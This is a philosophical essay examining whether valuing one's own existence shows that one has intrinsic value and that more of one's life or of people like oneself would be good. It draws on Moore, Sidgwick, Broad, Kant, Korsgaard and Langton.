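# The argument from one's own intrinsic value to the value of one's future existence

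## The argument, its steps and the terms it needs

A thing has intrinsic value when it is valuable for its own sake, and not merely as a means to something else. Many people believe they have this kind of value and would matter even if nobody had any use for them. It is easy to infer that if I am worth having in the world, it would be good for the world to have more of me, either more years of my life or more people like me. This inference bears on how people think about prolonging their lives, having children, and what is lost when one animal dies and another takes its place.

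In full, it runs like this:

1. I value my existence for its own sake.
2. So I have intrinsic value.
3. So it is intrinsically valuable that I exist.
4. So it would be intrinsically valuable for more of me to exist.

Each "so" in the argument marks a separate step. The *standpoint step*, from 1 to 2, goes from what someone values from their own standpoint to what has value. The *bearer step*, from 2 to 3, goes from the value of a person to the value of the fact that the person exists. The *quantity step*, from 3 to 4, goes from the value of my existing to the value of there being more of it.

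None of these steps is valid as it stands, because the truth of the earlier line does not guarantee the truth of the later one. This is not a serious objection by itself, since people often leave premises unstated and a defender can supply them. The gaps also do not show that line 4 is false. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure is good in itself, can believe that a longer happy life makes the world better without relying on lines 1 to 3.

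### The terms

One way to find intrinsic value is to keep asking why something is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses the example of helping people in need. Helping is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it brings them pleasure. If someone then asks why their pleasure is good, the answer may be that it just is. In that case their pleasure has intrinsic value, and helping them and meeting their needs derive their value from it.

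The definition combines two ideas, value "in itself" and value "for its own sake", and Christine Korsgaard pointed out in 1983 that something can have one without the other. Someone may value a beautifully enamelled frying pan for its own sake because of its role in their life, but that role is not a feature the pan has in itself. The older habit of using "intrinsic value" for both ideas doesn't harm the argument, as long as nobody assumes that what people value for its own sake must get its value from itself alone.

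The *bearer* of a value is the item that has it. Suppose a teacher says that her garden is worth all the trouble. The bearer might be the garden, the fact that the garden exists, or the pleasure she takes in it. The difference wouldn't matter in casual conversation, but it matters a good deal in the argument, because the bearer in line 2 is a person and the bearer in line 3 is a state of affairs (a way things are or might be). G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) was among the first books on what intrinsic value is, ascribed it sometimes to objects, such as books, and sometimes to the existence of objects. Philosophers still disagree about which kind of bearer is the right one.

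Something is *good for* an individual when it contributes to that individual's welfare, as regular exercise does. Being good for someone differs from being good in itself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a villain's excellent health is good for him, but one may still think it bad that he has it.

*Relative value* holds from the standpoint of a particular valuer or group, so different valuers may rank the same outcomes differently. *Neutral value* holds from no particular standpoint and gives everyone the same ranking. Garrett Cullity's *Neutral and Relative Value* (2015) illustrates the difference with two parents whose children compete for one job. If one parent's daughter gets it, that parent has reason to celebrate and the other has reason to be disappointed. Asking which of them is right misunderstands the situation, because they differ in the way that two card players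 do when the pile they draw from lies to one player's left and the other's right. If the children had applied for separate jobs and both succeeded, each parent could have recognized that both successes were good.

Cullity explains that an outcome is good relative to a person when it is fitting for that person to favour it. This is different from being good for the person, since the daughter's success may do nothing for her father's welfare. It is also different from being good in the person's opinion, since a father too depressed to feel anything about the news still has something to celebrate. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any such value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) records the complaint that nobody has yet separated relative from neutral value without assuming some contested theory.

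People can also respond to value in different ways. They *promote* it when they bring about more of what has it, and they *respect* it when they treat what already has it as its value requires. A nurse who hands out painkillers promotes comfort. When she asks a patient's permission before an examination, she respects the patient, without necessarily trying to increase the amount of anything. Philip Pettit used a similar distinction in 1997 to distinguish classical consequentialists, who hold that people ought always to do whatever would have the best results. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on value theory explains, they treat every value as something to promote.

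### From valuing oneself to having value

Line 1 describes an attitude. Line 2 ascribes a value, and strangers must also have reason to recognise that value if the rest of the argument is to interest anyone but the speaker. One premise that would get us from line 1 to line 2 is that whatever anyone values for its own sake has intrinsic value. This premise is very strong. Collectors value stamps for their own sake, and a spiteful man may value his rival's failure in the same way, so the premise would give both intrinsic value. It would be enough to assume the narrower premise that any being that values its own existence for its own sake has intrinsic value. The defender must then explain why this attitude confers or reveals value when so many others do not.

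Some people would rather start from the claim that their existence is good relative to them. This differs from line 1 because it could be true of someone too depressed to value anything. But it needs a similar bridging premise, from relative value to neutral value.

The step also changes what is valued, from my existence to me, and the bearer step changes it back. Someone could avoid both changes by arguing directly from "I value my existence" to "it is valuable that I exist". That argument wouldn't need the bearer step, but it would still have the standpoint problem.

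Philosophers in the tradition of Kant, who held that each person must see their own existence as an end in itself, have a candidate for the missing premise. Theunissen (2023), in *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, starts with means, which have value only if what they help has value. Spreading misinformation may help the cause of white nationalism, but that gives nobody a reason to spread it, because the cause is worthless. Kantians such as David Velleman and Joseph Raz extend the point to things that are good for people in their own right, such as art and learning. They argue that these things matter only if the people they are good for matter. On this view, anyone who takes their own good seriously is committed to thinking that they themselves have value.

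Theunissen once accepted that much but no longer does. She proposes instead that human beings have value because they can be good for themselves. They are valuers, with ends that give their actions a point, and this enables them to contribute to their own flourishing. Her proposal would let someone argue from something close to line 1 to an altered version of line 2. The version is altered because she thinks that all value, including a person's, consists in being good for someone or something, and she gives up the idea that a person's value is absolute.

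Some writers on animal ethics make the standpoint step much easier by defining intrinsic value as the value that a human being or other sentient animal places on its own existence. They contrast it with the value that others place on an animal as food, labour or company. Under this definition, line 2 restates line 1.

If intrinsic value is the value a being places on its own existence, then only beings that can value something have it, so line 3 cannot apply it to the fact that I exist. If line 3 means instead that I value the fact that I exist, it repeats line 1. Line 4 becomes a prediction that another person like me, if there were one, would also value his or her own existence. This is probably true, but it gives nobody a reason to bring that person into existence. To make lines 3 and 4 mean more than this, the arguer has to return to the ordinary meaning of "intrinsic value", and the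 definition does not support the lines in that sense. A 1981 Dutch government statement on animal protection used the phrase in a more demanding way, to say that animals have value in their own right and that their interests therefore no longer automatically come second to human ones. A definition alone cannot establish that claim, because it is about how people should treat animals.

### From a valuable person to a valuable fact

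The bearer step needs a premise that connects the value of things with the value of facts about them. Noah Lemos stated one in 1994, that if something is intrinsically good, then the fact that it exists is intrinsically good. Line 3 follows from this premise and line 2.

Lemos used his principle in the opposite direction, as Ben Bradley recounts in *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value* (2006). He described a world full of permanently unconscious people and judged that their existence adds no goodness to it. If the fact that they exist is not good, then by his principle the people are not intrinsically good either. The premise that would support the argument can therefore also be used to reject line 2. Which use a reader accepts will depend on whether they are less willing to give up the judgement about persons or the one about the world of unconscious people. A third option is to reject the principle,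 as Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen did in 1999.

Bradley thinks the two sides have partly been talking past each other, because "intrinsic value" stands for two concepts. What he calls Moorean value typically belongs to states of affairs, and whatever has it makes the world better. Kantian value belongs to people and perhaps other concrete things, and whatever has it deserves respect and consideration. He finds Lemos's principle plausible for Moorean value and less so for Kantian value. On this account, a doctor can owe respect to a permanently unconscious patient without believing that the patient's bare existence improves the world. If Bradley is right, someone who reads line 2 in the Kantian sense and line 3 in the Moorean sense has not yet been given a reason to infer line 3 from line 2.

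### What "more of me" could mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on value theory describes a theory on which calling pleasure good means that, other things being equal, it is better for there to be more pleasure. Line 4 would follow at once if line 3 worked like that, but pleasure is a kind of stuff and a person is not. As the entry remarks, people can ask whether Sue or Huw is the better dancer without specifying an amount of Sue or Huw. The fact that I exist does not come in amounts either. So "more of me" needs an interpretation before anyone can say which premise would support it, and there are at least three possible interpretations.

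- **A longer life.** The same person exists for more time. The premise would be that if it is valuable that someone exists, it is more valuable that they exist for longer.
- **A further person like me.** Somebody else, with a separate life, has the features that make me valuable. The premise would be that each new person with those features adds value to the world.
- **A duplicate.** A being exists that is physically and psychologically just like me at the moment of its making. The premise would be that whatever is valuable about my existing is there again in the duplicate's existing, and counts a second time.

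It is easy to use "more of me" in two senses without noticing. Suppose Ana enjoys her life, and a treatment would give her twenty more good years. She reasons: "More of me would be good for me. A stranger with my temperament, starting life next year in another town, would be more of me. So that stranger's existence would be good for me." Her first premise is true if "more of me" means a longer life, and her second is true if it means another person like her. Her conclusion is false because none of the stranger's years would be Ana's, however well the stranger's life goes.

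Even the longer-life reading needs its premise. Bradley compares two states of affairs, that Jane is mildly happy for ten seconds and that she is extremely happy for ten years. The ten years are plainly worth more, but Jane figures equally in both states, so her value cannot account for the difference. She figures just as much in ten years of extreme unhappiness, so if her value made the happy years valuable, it should make the miserable ones valuable too. Bradley allows that none of these states might matter if Jane herself did not, but he denies that they get their value from hers. A defender of line 4 therefore has to say what the extra years contribute beyond the fact that they are Jane's.

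On the further-person reading, there is some support for applying line 2 to the newcomer. Philosophers generally hold that a thing's value depends on its other features, so if I am valuable because I can think and love, anyone else who can do the same would seem to be valuable too. But it doesn't follow that adding the newcomer makes the whole better. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, a thesis he called the principle of organic unities. C. D. Broad's example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that two tunes may each be pleasing but make a horrible noise together. Someone who wants to derive line 4 by addition has to explain why people are not like the tunes in this respect.

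### A friend and a painting

The later steps are easier to see when the valuable thing is not oneself. Suppose a man who values a friend for her own sake concludes that she has intrinsic value, then that it is intrinsically valuable that she exists, and then that it would be intrinsically valuable for more of her to exist. He may well accept the first conclusion, and he is probably glad that she exists. He also wants her to live a long time. But he can think all this without wanting a second one of her, and if she died, somebody equally funny and kind would not replace what he had lost.

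A painting has no welfare, but a curator who thinks a Vermeer irreplaceable will still insure it, keep it out of the sun and lend it reluctantly. That attitude doesn't commit her to wishing there were two of it. She might be delighted if an unknown Vermeer were found, but that would be another painting, with merits of its own.

The same examples raise doubts about the bearer step. Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1993 that we direct love, respect and affection at people, animals and things themselves, not at facts about them. She also argued that it makes sense to care about most facts only because it makes sense to care about whoever or whatever they concern. The man loves his friend and is glad, for her sake, that she exists. If Anderson is right that caring about the person comes first, he can value his friend and still have to ask which facts about her are worth wanting.

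Shelly Kagan's example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation separates the two steps. Kagan suggests that destroying the pen might make the world less valuable, even leaving aside the pen's usefulness to historians and museums. If so, the example would support the bearer step, at least for this kind of object, because the world would be better for having the pen in it. It would not support the quantity step, because the pen's value comes from its history, which a new pen of the same make would lack. Bradley replies that the pen may deserve careful handling even if its existence doesn't make the world better, though he grants that it is not obvious this reply works.

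## The egoist who says that his own good is good: Sidgwick and Moore

In moral philosophy, egoism is the doctrine that each person ought to pursue their own greatest happiness as their ultimate end. An egoist can be a generous neighbour if he thinks generosity is the best way to make himself happy. Like the speaker in line 1, he values something of his own for its own sake, so his case is a good test of the standpoint step.

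Henry Sidgwick, G. E. Moore and C. D. Broad argued for decades about the egoist who says that his own good is good. Hurka (2014), in *Common Themes from Sidgwick to Ewing*, places all three in one school of British ethics, which began with Sidgwick's main book in 1874. The three wrote mostly about happiness, but much of what they said also applies to existence, because it doesn't depend on which of his own goods the egoist pursues.

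### Sidgwick's two egoists

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick asks whether any argument could lead an egoist to utilitarianism, the view that everyone's happiness is the proper end of action. He thinks the answer depends on how the egoist states his principle.

If the egoist says only that he ought to take his own happiness as his ultimate end, Sidgwick sees no way to argue him out of it, because nobody can prove that the difference between his own happiness and another person's isn't all-important for him. A utilitarian can still point out that keeping moral rules tends to be pleasant and breaking them painful. This may persuade the egoist to keep the rules, but only as a means to his own happiness.

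Suppose the egoist adds that his happiness is good "from the point of view of the Universe". He may do this without noticing, for instance by saying that nature designed him to seek his own happiness. Sidgwick can then reply that, from that point of view, his happiness cannot matter more than anyone else's equal happiness. If the egoist accepts this, he has reasoned from his own principle to universal happiness as the end.

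Anyone who starts from "I value my existence for its own sake" faces the same choice. If she claims nothing more, she can't be refuted, but she hasn't given a stranger any reason to care whether she exists. If she says that her existence is good from the point of view of the universe, she has reached something like line 2, and she must say the same of everyone whose existence is like hers in the relevant respects. She might answer that she is unusually kind or gifted. But on that answer, her kindness or gift is what makes her existence good, and other people can have those too.

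Sidgwick also thought that if a utilitarian has to explain why I should give up my happiness for someone else's, an egoist should have to explain why I should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. The question is hardest for those who agree with David Hume that the self is only a series of connected experiences, since they need a reason for one part of the series to care about another. Sidgwick didn't press the point, because common sense doesn't ask people to justify looking after their own interests. But someone who wants a longer life is already treating its later years as hers in a way that matters.

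### Moore's charge of contradiction

Moore (1903), in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, argues that Sidgwick let the cautious egoist off too lightly, because even his position contradicts itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. What can belong to me is a good thing, such as a pleasure, or my possession of it. The goodness cannot belong to me.
2. So "my own good" can mean only that something I have is good absolutely, or that my having it is good absolutely.
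3. If it is good absolutely that I have something, everyone else has as much reason to aim at my having it as I do.
4. So if my happiness ought to be my sole ultimate end, it must be the sole good, the only thing anyone ought to aim at.
5. Egoists hold that each person's happiness ought to be that person's sole ultimate end.
6. So egoists must hold that each person's happiness is the sole good. Many different things would then each be the only good thing there is, which is impossible.

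Moore thinks that nothing can be good privately or for one person only, just as nothing can exist in that way.

Moore then considers four things Sidgwick could mean by calling something an ultimate end "for" one person: that only this person will have it, that it is the only thing he ought to aim at, that he desires it or thinks it good, or that it is especially appropriate for him to aim at what will be his. Moore argues that none of these helps the egoist. If only I will have a certain pleasure, it is still rational to pursue it only if my having it is good absolutely. If I should attend only to myself, this must be because I do the most good that way, which makes my happiness a means. If I merely think my happiness good, I may be wrong. And if it is appropriate for me to aim at what is mine, Moore says this can only mean that my doing so is itself good absolutely.

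Moore's treatment of appropriateness is the least convincing part of his argument. It is fitting to fear a charging bear, but this doesn't mean that the world is better for containing the fear. If fittingness is not a kind of absolute goodness, then Moore overlooked a meaning of "my own good", namely relative value, which Cullity explains in terms of fittingness.

The first premise is also weaker than it looks. Moore is right that nobody owns the goodness of a pleasure, but "good for me" need not describe ownership. It may describe a relation, as "on my left" does, and Moore would need some other reason to deny this.

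If Moore's argument succeeded, it would give some help to someone trying to make the standpoint step. A person who says "my existence is good relative to me" would be saying that it is good absolutely, if she was saying anything true about its value. But the argument would not help someone who starts from "I value my existence", because Moore insists that people can value what isn't good. Anyone who relied on the argument would also have to accept the third premise, which implies that everyone else has as much reason as she does to want her to exist.

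J. S. Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, had offered a well-known version of the step for happiness. He argued that the general happiness is desirable because each person desires their own happiness. Moore replied that, even if desiring something could show that it is desirable, Mill's premise would lead to egoism. If each of a thousand people desires only their own happiness, none of them desires the happiness of all.

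### Broad's consistent egoist

In *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines* (1942), Broad accepts much of what Moore says about goodness but finds no contradiction in egoism. By "Smith's good" he means the good experiences and dispositions that are Smith's, not a special, private kind of goodness. Broad's egoist can admit that if one of his own experiences is good, a precisely similar experience of somebody else's is equally good. He denies only that he has a duty to produce good experiences regardless of who will have them. He thinks he has a direct obligation to produce them in himself, and grants that other people have the same obligation towards themselves.

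On this view there are as many ultimate ends as there are people. Broad sees no contradiction in that, and says Moore assumed that there must be one state of affairs that everyone ought to aim at. Sidgwick made this assumption openly, as an axiom that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally. Broad's egoist contradicts the axiom, but this refutes the egoist only if the axiom is true.

Moore gave egoism a section in his replies to critics in the same volume, Schilpp's *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore* (1942), and Broad returned to the dispute in *G. E. Moore's latest published views on ethics* (1961). Moore had already claimed in *Principia Ethica* that an action can be justified only by its bringing about the greatest possible amount of absolute good, which would rule out Broad's egoist. Broad agrees that anyone who finds a principle of this kind self-evident can safely reject egoism.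 But the principle is a moral claim, and an egoist who denies it may be mistaken without contradicting himself.

Broad was unsympathetic to egoism and thought common sense would reject it as grossly immoral. In *The Decline of Egoism*, Robert Shaver (2022) argues that most of the arguments philosophers gave against egoism just after Sidgwick are poor, but he takes seriously the objection that people have reasons to act other than their own advantage. For example, a swimmer has a reason to pull a drowning child out of a river, and it would be odd to look for that reason in what the swimmer stands to gain.

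This objection counts against making one's own good the only end, but it leaves room for the weaker view that one's own good, or the good of people one is close to, has a special claim. Broad thought common sense accepts something like this, which he called self-referential altruism. He pictured each person at the centre of concentric circles, with parents, children and benefactors near the middle and strangers at the edge. Writing during the war, he observed that Englishmen thought a German ought to make sacrifices for Germany even when this harmed England, and that Germans thought the same about Englishmen. He took this agreement to suggest that the obligation is objective and not just a prejudice in favour of one's own side.

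Broad's egoist shows that people can give themselves special weight without believing that they are especially valuable. Egoists of this kind can defend a special concern for their own existence, but they can't use that concern as evidence that the world is better because they exist.

### One treatment for two people

Ana enjoys her life and wants the treatment that would give her twenty more good years. Now Ben wants it too, and there is only one course, which either of them can have. The numbers below show what each outcome is worth from each person's standpoint, where 0 is the value of nobody getting the treatment.

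| | Ana lives longer | Ben lives longer |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to Ana | 5 | 1 |
| Relative to Ben | 1 | 5 |

Ana and Ben each value their own existence most. If value can be relative, both rankings may be correct, and Ana can accept Ben's without giving up hers. But a doctor who has to choose between Ana and Ben needs a premise beyond the table to work out which outcome is better from no particular standpoint.

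They could make Ana's ranking the neutral one, so that everybody should rank her longer life above Ben's. Ben could argue the same way for his own, and if both arguments worked, each outcome would be better than the other. This is a contradiction of the kind Moore had in mind, and it arises because Ana and Ben have each turned a relative ranking into a neutral one.

Adding up the columns gives 6 for each outcome, but this shows a tie only if Ana's 5 and Ben's 5 measure the same amount of value and both standpoints count equally. If Ana's row had read 50 and 10, her ranking would have been the same, but the totals would have been 51 for her longer life and 15 for Ben's, only because her numbers were bigger. To prevent this, we need a common scale, which we can't get from the fact that each person values their own life most.

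A more direct premise would be that twenty more good years are neutrally good, and equally good whoever lives them. Ana's extra years and Ben's then have the same value for everybody, say 5. This respectable moral view supports the claim that Ana's longer life would be good in itself, but it gives her no more reason to extend her life than to extend Ben's. Moore accepted this consequence, holding that I should choose between my own good and other people's by exactly the same principle I use to choose which of two other people to please.

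The view can even count against Ana. Suppose she could take a large dose, which would add ten years to her life and cost Ben eight of his, or a small dose, which would add eight years to hers and cost him one. If all the years are equally good, the large dose produces a net gain of two years and the small dose a net gain of seven. Broad uses cases with this structure as his main argument for what he calls ethical neutralism, the theory that nobody has a special duty to himself or to others as such. A neutralist tells Ana to take the small dose, while an egoist has to tell her to take the large one.

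A neutralist can still let Ana spend most of her time looking after herself. On the reasoning Broad describes, people have limited power to help others and limited knowledge of what others need, so more good may come about if each concentrates on a small group that includes themselves. This gives Ana a practical reason to go to her own medical appointments. It doesn't give her interests extra weight when she and Ben want the same treatment and she knows as much about his prospects as about her own.

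Ana and Ben both rank either outcome above nobody getting the treatment. Their agreement doesn't show that the outcomes are neutrally good, because Ben's cousin, who expects to inherit his house, might rank Ben's longer life below 0. We could say that her ranking is mistaken, but we would need a reason, and the number of people who agree with Ana wouldn't give us one.

### Is "good relative to Ana" intelligible?

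The table assumes that "good relative to Ana" means something, an idea Smith (2003) defends in *Neutral and Relative Value after Moore*. He says that if goodness is relative in this way, it is not absurd for each person's happiness to be good relative to that person. Moore's contradiction then disappears, because "the sole good relative to Ana" and "the sole good relative to Ben" can refer to different things, just as "Ana's only brother" and "Ben's only brother" can.

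Smith himself explains the relation with a dispositional theory of value, which defines what is good in terms of what people would desire under suitable conditions. Schroeder (2008), in *Value and the Right Kind of Reason*, says that Smith's paper also relies heavily on the idea that for something to be good is for it to be desirable, in the sense that someone ought to desire it. Value could be relative on such a view. For example, perhaps Ana ought to desire her own recovery more than Ben's, and Ben ought to desire his more than hers.

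The same critic made the most thorough attack on relative value a year earlier, in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'* (Schroeder 2007). The paper discusses philosophers who use relative value to build a moral theory on which each person ought to bring about what is best relative to them. They want to explain, for example, why Franz ought not to commit a murder even to prevent Hans and Jens from committing one each. They say that Franz's murder is worse relative to Franz than the other two put together, and that the same is true of Hans's murder relative to Hans and Jens's relative to Jens. Schroeder agrees that such a theory, which gives each person a separate ranking of outcomes, has a coherent structure, but he doubts that the rankings have anything to do with goodness.

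He makes the point by inventing a theory called Agent-Relative Orangeology, on which everyone ought to bring about the most of what is "orange relative to" them, a phrase nobody understands. If "good relative to" is only a technical term for whatever would make the moral theory correct, it is no clearer than "orange relative to", and the word "good" merely makes the theory sound more attractive.

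He thinks the obvious translations into ordinary English don't help. "Good relative to Ana" can't mean "good for Ana", since she may have promised Ben to do something that she would be better off not doing. Also, rain is good for trees, but nobody thinks trees have a moral outlook. "Good from Ana's point of view" doesn't help if it means that her point of view represents her longer life as simply better than Ben's, while Ben's represents the reverse. At least one of those points of view is then wrong, and both are wrong if the two lives would be equally good.

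Schroeder also finds in Smith the suggestion that "good" works like "I" and changes its meaning with the speaker. He objects that this would allow Ana to say, "Ben speaks truly when he says that it would be better for him to get the treatment than for me to; nevertheless, it would not be better." This sounds confused, whereas a remark of the same form is ordinary with "I", as when Ana says that Ben speaks truly in saying "I am in Boston", although she is not in Boston herself. Schroeder concludes that nothing deserves the name "agent-relative value".

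Cullity's account may answer part of this, since people understood that it is fitting for a father to celebrate his own daughter's success long before any philosopher needed the idea for a theory. Fletcher's *The Locative Analysis of Good For Formulated and Defended* likewise separates what a person has reason to favour from what that person believes to be simply good. If "good relative to Ana" is understood in terms of reasons, it doesn't attribute a mistake to her, because it doesn't report what she believes.

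But this answer also makes the word "good" less important. If "her longer life is good relative to Ana" means that Ana has special reason to favour it, we can say so without mentioning value. Schroeder could accept that Ana has such reasons and still deny that they reveal a kind of goodness. Either way, anyone who makes the standpoint step has to start from Ana's reasons and show that other people have them too.

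Some philosophers go further than Smith and say that nothing is simply good. Philippa Foot argues, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, that when people appear to call something simply good, they may be leaving out whom it is good for. Christine Korsgaard holds a related view, that all good is good for someone. If they are right, the standpoint step can't establish what the arguer wanted, a value that holds apart from anyone for whom things can be good.

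### What Ana can still say

None of this should stop Ana from wanting the treatment. If she has special reason to favour her own life, she has reason to see a doctor, save money for her old age and put her name on the waiting list. She can say this to Ben, who can understand it because his own reasons have the same form. She can also say that twenty more years would be better relative to her than none, provided that she has reason to care about those years as her own. Smith has suggested making value relative to times as well as to people. On that view, even this proviso would need a defence, because what is best relative to Ana today might differ from what is best relative to her at eighty.

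Her special concern for her own years doesn't extend to those of a stranger who shares her temperament. She might be pleased that such a person was going to exist, or slightly uncomfortable. To show that the stranger's existence would be good in a way Ben and the doctor should also recognise, she would need a neutral premise about people of that kind, and that premise would count equally in favour of people like Ben.

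## Kant's claim that each person must see their own existence as an end in itself

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argues that every human being has to regard their own existence as an end in itself, and that the reason for this applies to everyone else too. He therefore thought that people can't value their own happiness and claim nothing more, as Sidgwick's cautious egoist does. If Kant is right, line 1 describes more than an attitude that some people have and others lack, and there is a way to get from it to something like line 2.

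For Kant, an end in itself is a being whose existence has worth in itself and which nobody may use merely as a means. He has no objection to passengers using a bus driver to get to work, but he would object if they treated her as part of the bus, with no ends of her own. Under his Formula of Humanity, we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he means the capacity to choose ends by reasoning, which beings of other species could have too.

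### The passage in the *Groundwork*

Scholars cite the passage as 4:428–429, after the volume and pages of the standard German edition. Kant first asks whether anything has worth that doesn't depend on something else, and he goes through the candidates. The things people want have worth only because people want them. The wants themselves are no better, since he thinks a rational being would wish to be free of them. Natural things without reason have worth only as means. That leaves rational beings, whom he calls persons because their nature already marks them out as ends in themselves. He then argues as follows:

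1. Each human being necessarily represents their own existence as an end in itself. So far, this is only a subjective principle of human action.
2. Every other rational being represents its existence in the same way, on the same rational ground that holds for me.
3. So the principle is also objective, and it must be possible to derive all the laws of the will from it.

The word "necessarily" makes Kant's first claim stronger than "I value my existence for its own sake". He describes how people must think of themselves when they act, which may differ from how they feel about themselves. He calls the principle subjective because he has not yet shown that it guides anyone other than the person who holds it.

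The conclusion depends on the words "the same rational ground" in the second claim. If Ana is right to regard herself as an end because of some feature that Ben also has, she can't consistently deny that he is an end. The conclusion wouldn't follow if the claim meant only that other people value themselves too, because Ana and Ben could each value their own life without either life being an end for the other person.

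Kant knew that he hadn't yet supported this claim. In a footnote he calls it a postulate and says that the grounds for it are in the book's third and last section. There he argues that a being that can act only under the idea of its own freedom is, for practical purposes, really free, and that we must attribute freedom to every rational being, not just to ourselves. When Ben is deciding whether to ask for the treatment, he can't regard his decision as something that will simply happen to him, any more than Ana can.

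Even so, Broad's egoist could accept that Ben has the same ground as Ana and conclude that each has a separate end, their own existence. Kant can rule this out only if the ground is rational nature itself, wherever it is found, and not the fact that a certain rational being is oneself.

Some interpreters doubt that the passage is about value. Nyholm (2016), in *On Kant's Idea of Humanity as an End in Itself*, points out that Kant seems to treat the Formula of Humanity as equivalent to another formula, on which we must act only on principles that we could will as universal laws. That formula doesn't appear to attribute value to anything. If the two are equivalent, it is odd to read the Formula of Humanity as resting on a special value of humanity.

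### Korsgaard's argument from choosing

Christine Korsgaard offered a well-known account of what the ground might be in "Kant's Formula of Humanity" (1986), and gave a later version in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, summarises the original argument roughly like this:

1. Because we are rational, we can't decide to pursue an end unless we take it to be good.
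2. Most of our ends are simply things we want, and such things aren't intrinsically valuable.
3. So we need some other explanation of why we take them to be good. The explanation is that we think we can confer value on our ends by rationally choosing them.
4. In thinking this, we attribute a fundamental kind of value to ourselves.

Philosophers call this the regress argument because it works backwards from something good to the conditions that make it good. Kahn (2023), in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, illustrates it with a piece of chocolate. If I decide to eat the chocolate, I take eating it to be good. It is good partly because I want it, but wanting isn't enough, since someone with gout may want red meat that will make him ill. Eating the chocolate must also contribute to my happiness. On Kant's view, my happiness is good only if I deserve it, and I deserve it only if I have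 a good will. Korsgaard regards a good will as the perfected capacity for rational choice. The regress stops there because the goodness of this capacity doesn't depend on any further condition.

Moore would reject the second premise, since he thought that some things are good whether or not anyone cares about them. Korsgaard replies that we have no insight into such values and know only that some things are good or bad for us. Kahn similarly says that we have no instrument for detecting goodness.

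*The Sources of Normativity* starts from what Korsgaard calls practical identities, the descriptions under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living. Stern and Watts (2019) reconstruct the argument in *Valuing Humanity*. Suppose a woman gets up for a night shift because she is a nurse. She couldn't treat this as a reason unless she saw some value in being one. But she might have been a teacher instead, so the value she sees in being a nurse needs an explanation. Korsgaard's explanation is that she is a reflective being who can't act without reasons and therefore needs some identity to supply them. In valuing being a nurse, she also values herself as a being of this kind.

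Both versions are meant to show that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to valuing their own humanity, and that consistency then requires them to value everyone else's. Kahn explains that I value my capacity for rational choice simply as that capacity, not as the capacity of someone who likes coffee or enjoys philosophy, so I must respect it wherever it occurs.

### Does a source of value have to be valuable?

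Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, doubts almost every step in this argument. She says I could think my actions rational without thinking my ends good, and I could think my ends good without supposing that I made them good. I could also claim the power to confer value but deny that other people have that power. Even if I granted that others have intrinsic value, they might not have it.

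Her best-known objection is that what produces something valuable need not be valuable itself. War can produce good poets, and chicken manure can produce good roses. Likewise, if we are the source of the value of our ends, that is no reason to think that we are valuable.

A similar difficulty is that a condition of something's value need not be valuable itself. A cure for a disease is valuable to me only if I have the disease, but having the disease isn't valuable. Walden (2023), in *Great Beyond All Comparison*, answers that the disease is just a fact about my situation, and that the cure gets its value from my health, which is worth having. This deals with the example, but it leaves open whether rational choice is more like my health, a source of value, or more like the disease, just a fact about my situation.

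In her 2021 essay, Korsgaard says that she no longer needs the general thesis that a condition of all value must be valuable. She now appeals to what it means to value a person. If you value a friend who is an actor, you treat her audition as important and drive her to it, even if you find the play dull. You treat your own interests as important in much the same way, just because they are yours. According to Korsgaard, treating your interests this way already amounts to valuing yourself.

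This is a good reply to the manure example, because Korsgaard no longer infers the value of the source from the value of what it produces. But it shows only that people who act on their interests value themselves, which is close to line 1. Korsgaard doesn't see the gap that Langton sees between this and line 2, because she thinks we should explain value in terms of valuing. She still has to show why Ana's valuing herself requires Ben to value her too.

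Langton uses the case of Maria von Herbert to test the idea that value comes from valuing. Maria, a young student of Kant's work, wrote to him in despair in 1791 after a love affair went wrong. By the time of her second letter, nothing attracted her and she considered herself superfluous. Korsgaard had come to think that human beings confer value even on themselves. If that is the only way they get value, and Maria no longer valued herself, she was right to think she didn't matter. Korsgaard could answer that Maria still cared enough about her question to write to Kant, and so still valued herself to some degree. But surely her value didn't depend on whether she had the energy to write a letter.

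Langton also points out that value of this kind could be intrinsic in one sense. If Maria's value depended only on her relation to herself, she could have it even if nothing else existed, so it would pass Moore's test for intrinsic value. But she would lose it as soon as she stopped valuing herself. So a person could reach line 2 this way without showing that they have a value others must recognise regardless of that person's state of mind.

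Langton thinks Kant agreed with her. Kant said that not even God could be the author of the moral laws, and that the moral law interests us because it is valid, rather than being valid because it interests us. On this reading, Maria has her worth whether or not she or anyone else cares about it. This protects line 2 but makes line 1 unnecessary, since people who value themselves would be responding to a worth they would have anyway. Korsgaard would then ask again how we are supposed to detect this worth.

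In *Value without Regress*, Timmermann (2006) denies that the passage contains a regress. In his view, Kant is only surveying candidates for an objective end, and wisely doesn't hold that people are special because they confer value on what they choose. Timmermann also says that Korsgaard blurs Kant's sharp distinction between moral and non-moral goodness. The goodness of a piece of chocolate may have a different source from the worth of a person, and if so, we can't argue from the first to the second. On this reading Kant avoids Langton's objection, but the survey supports its result only if Kant considered all the candidates and was right to reject the others.

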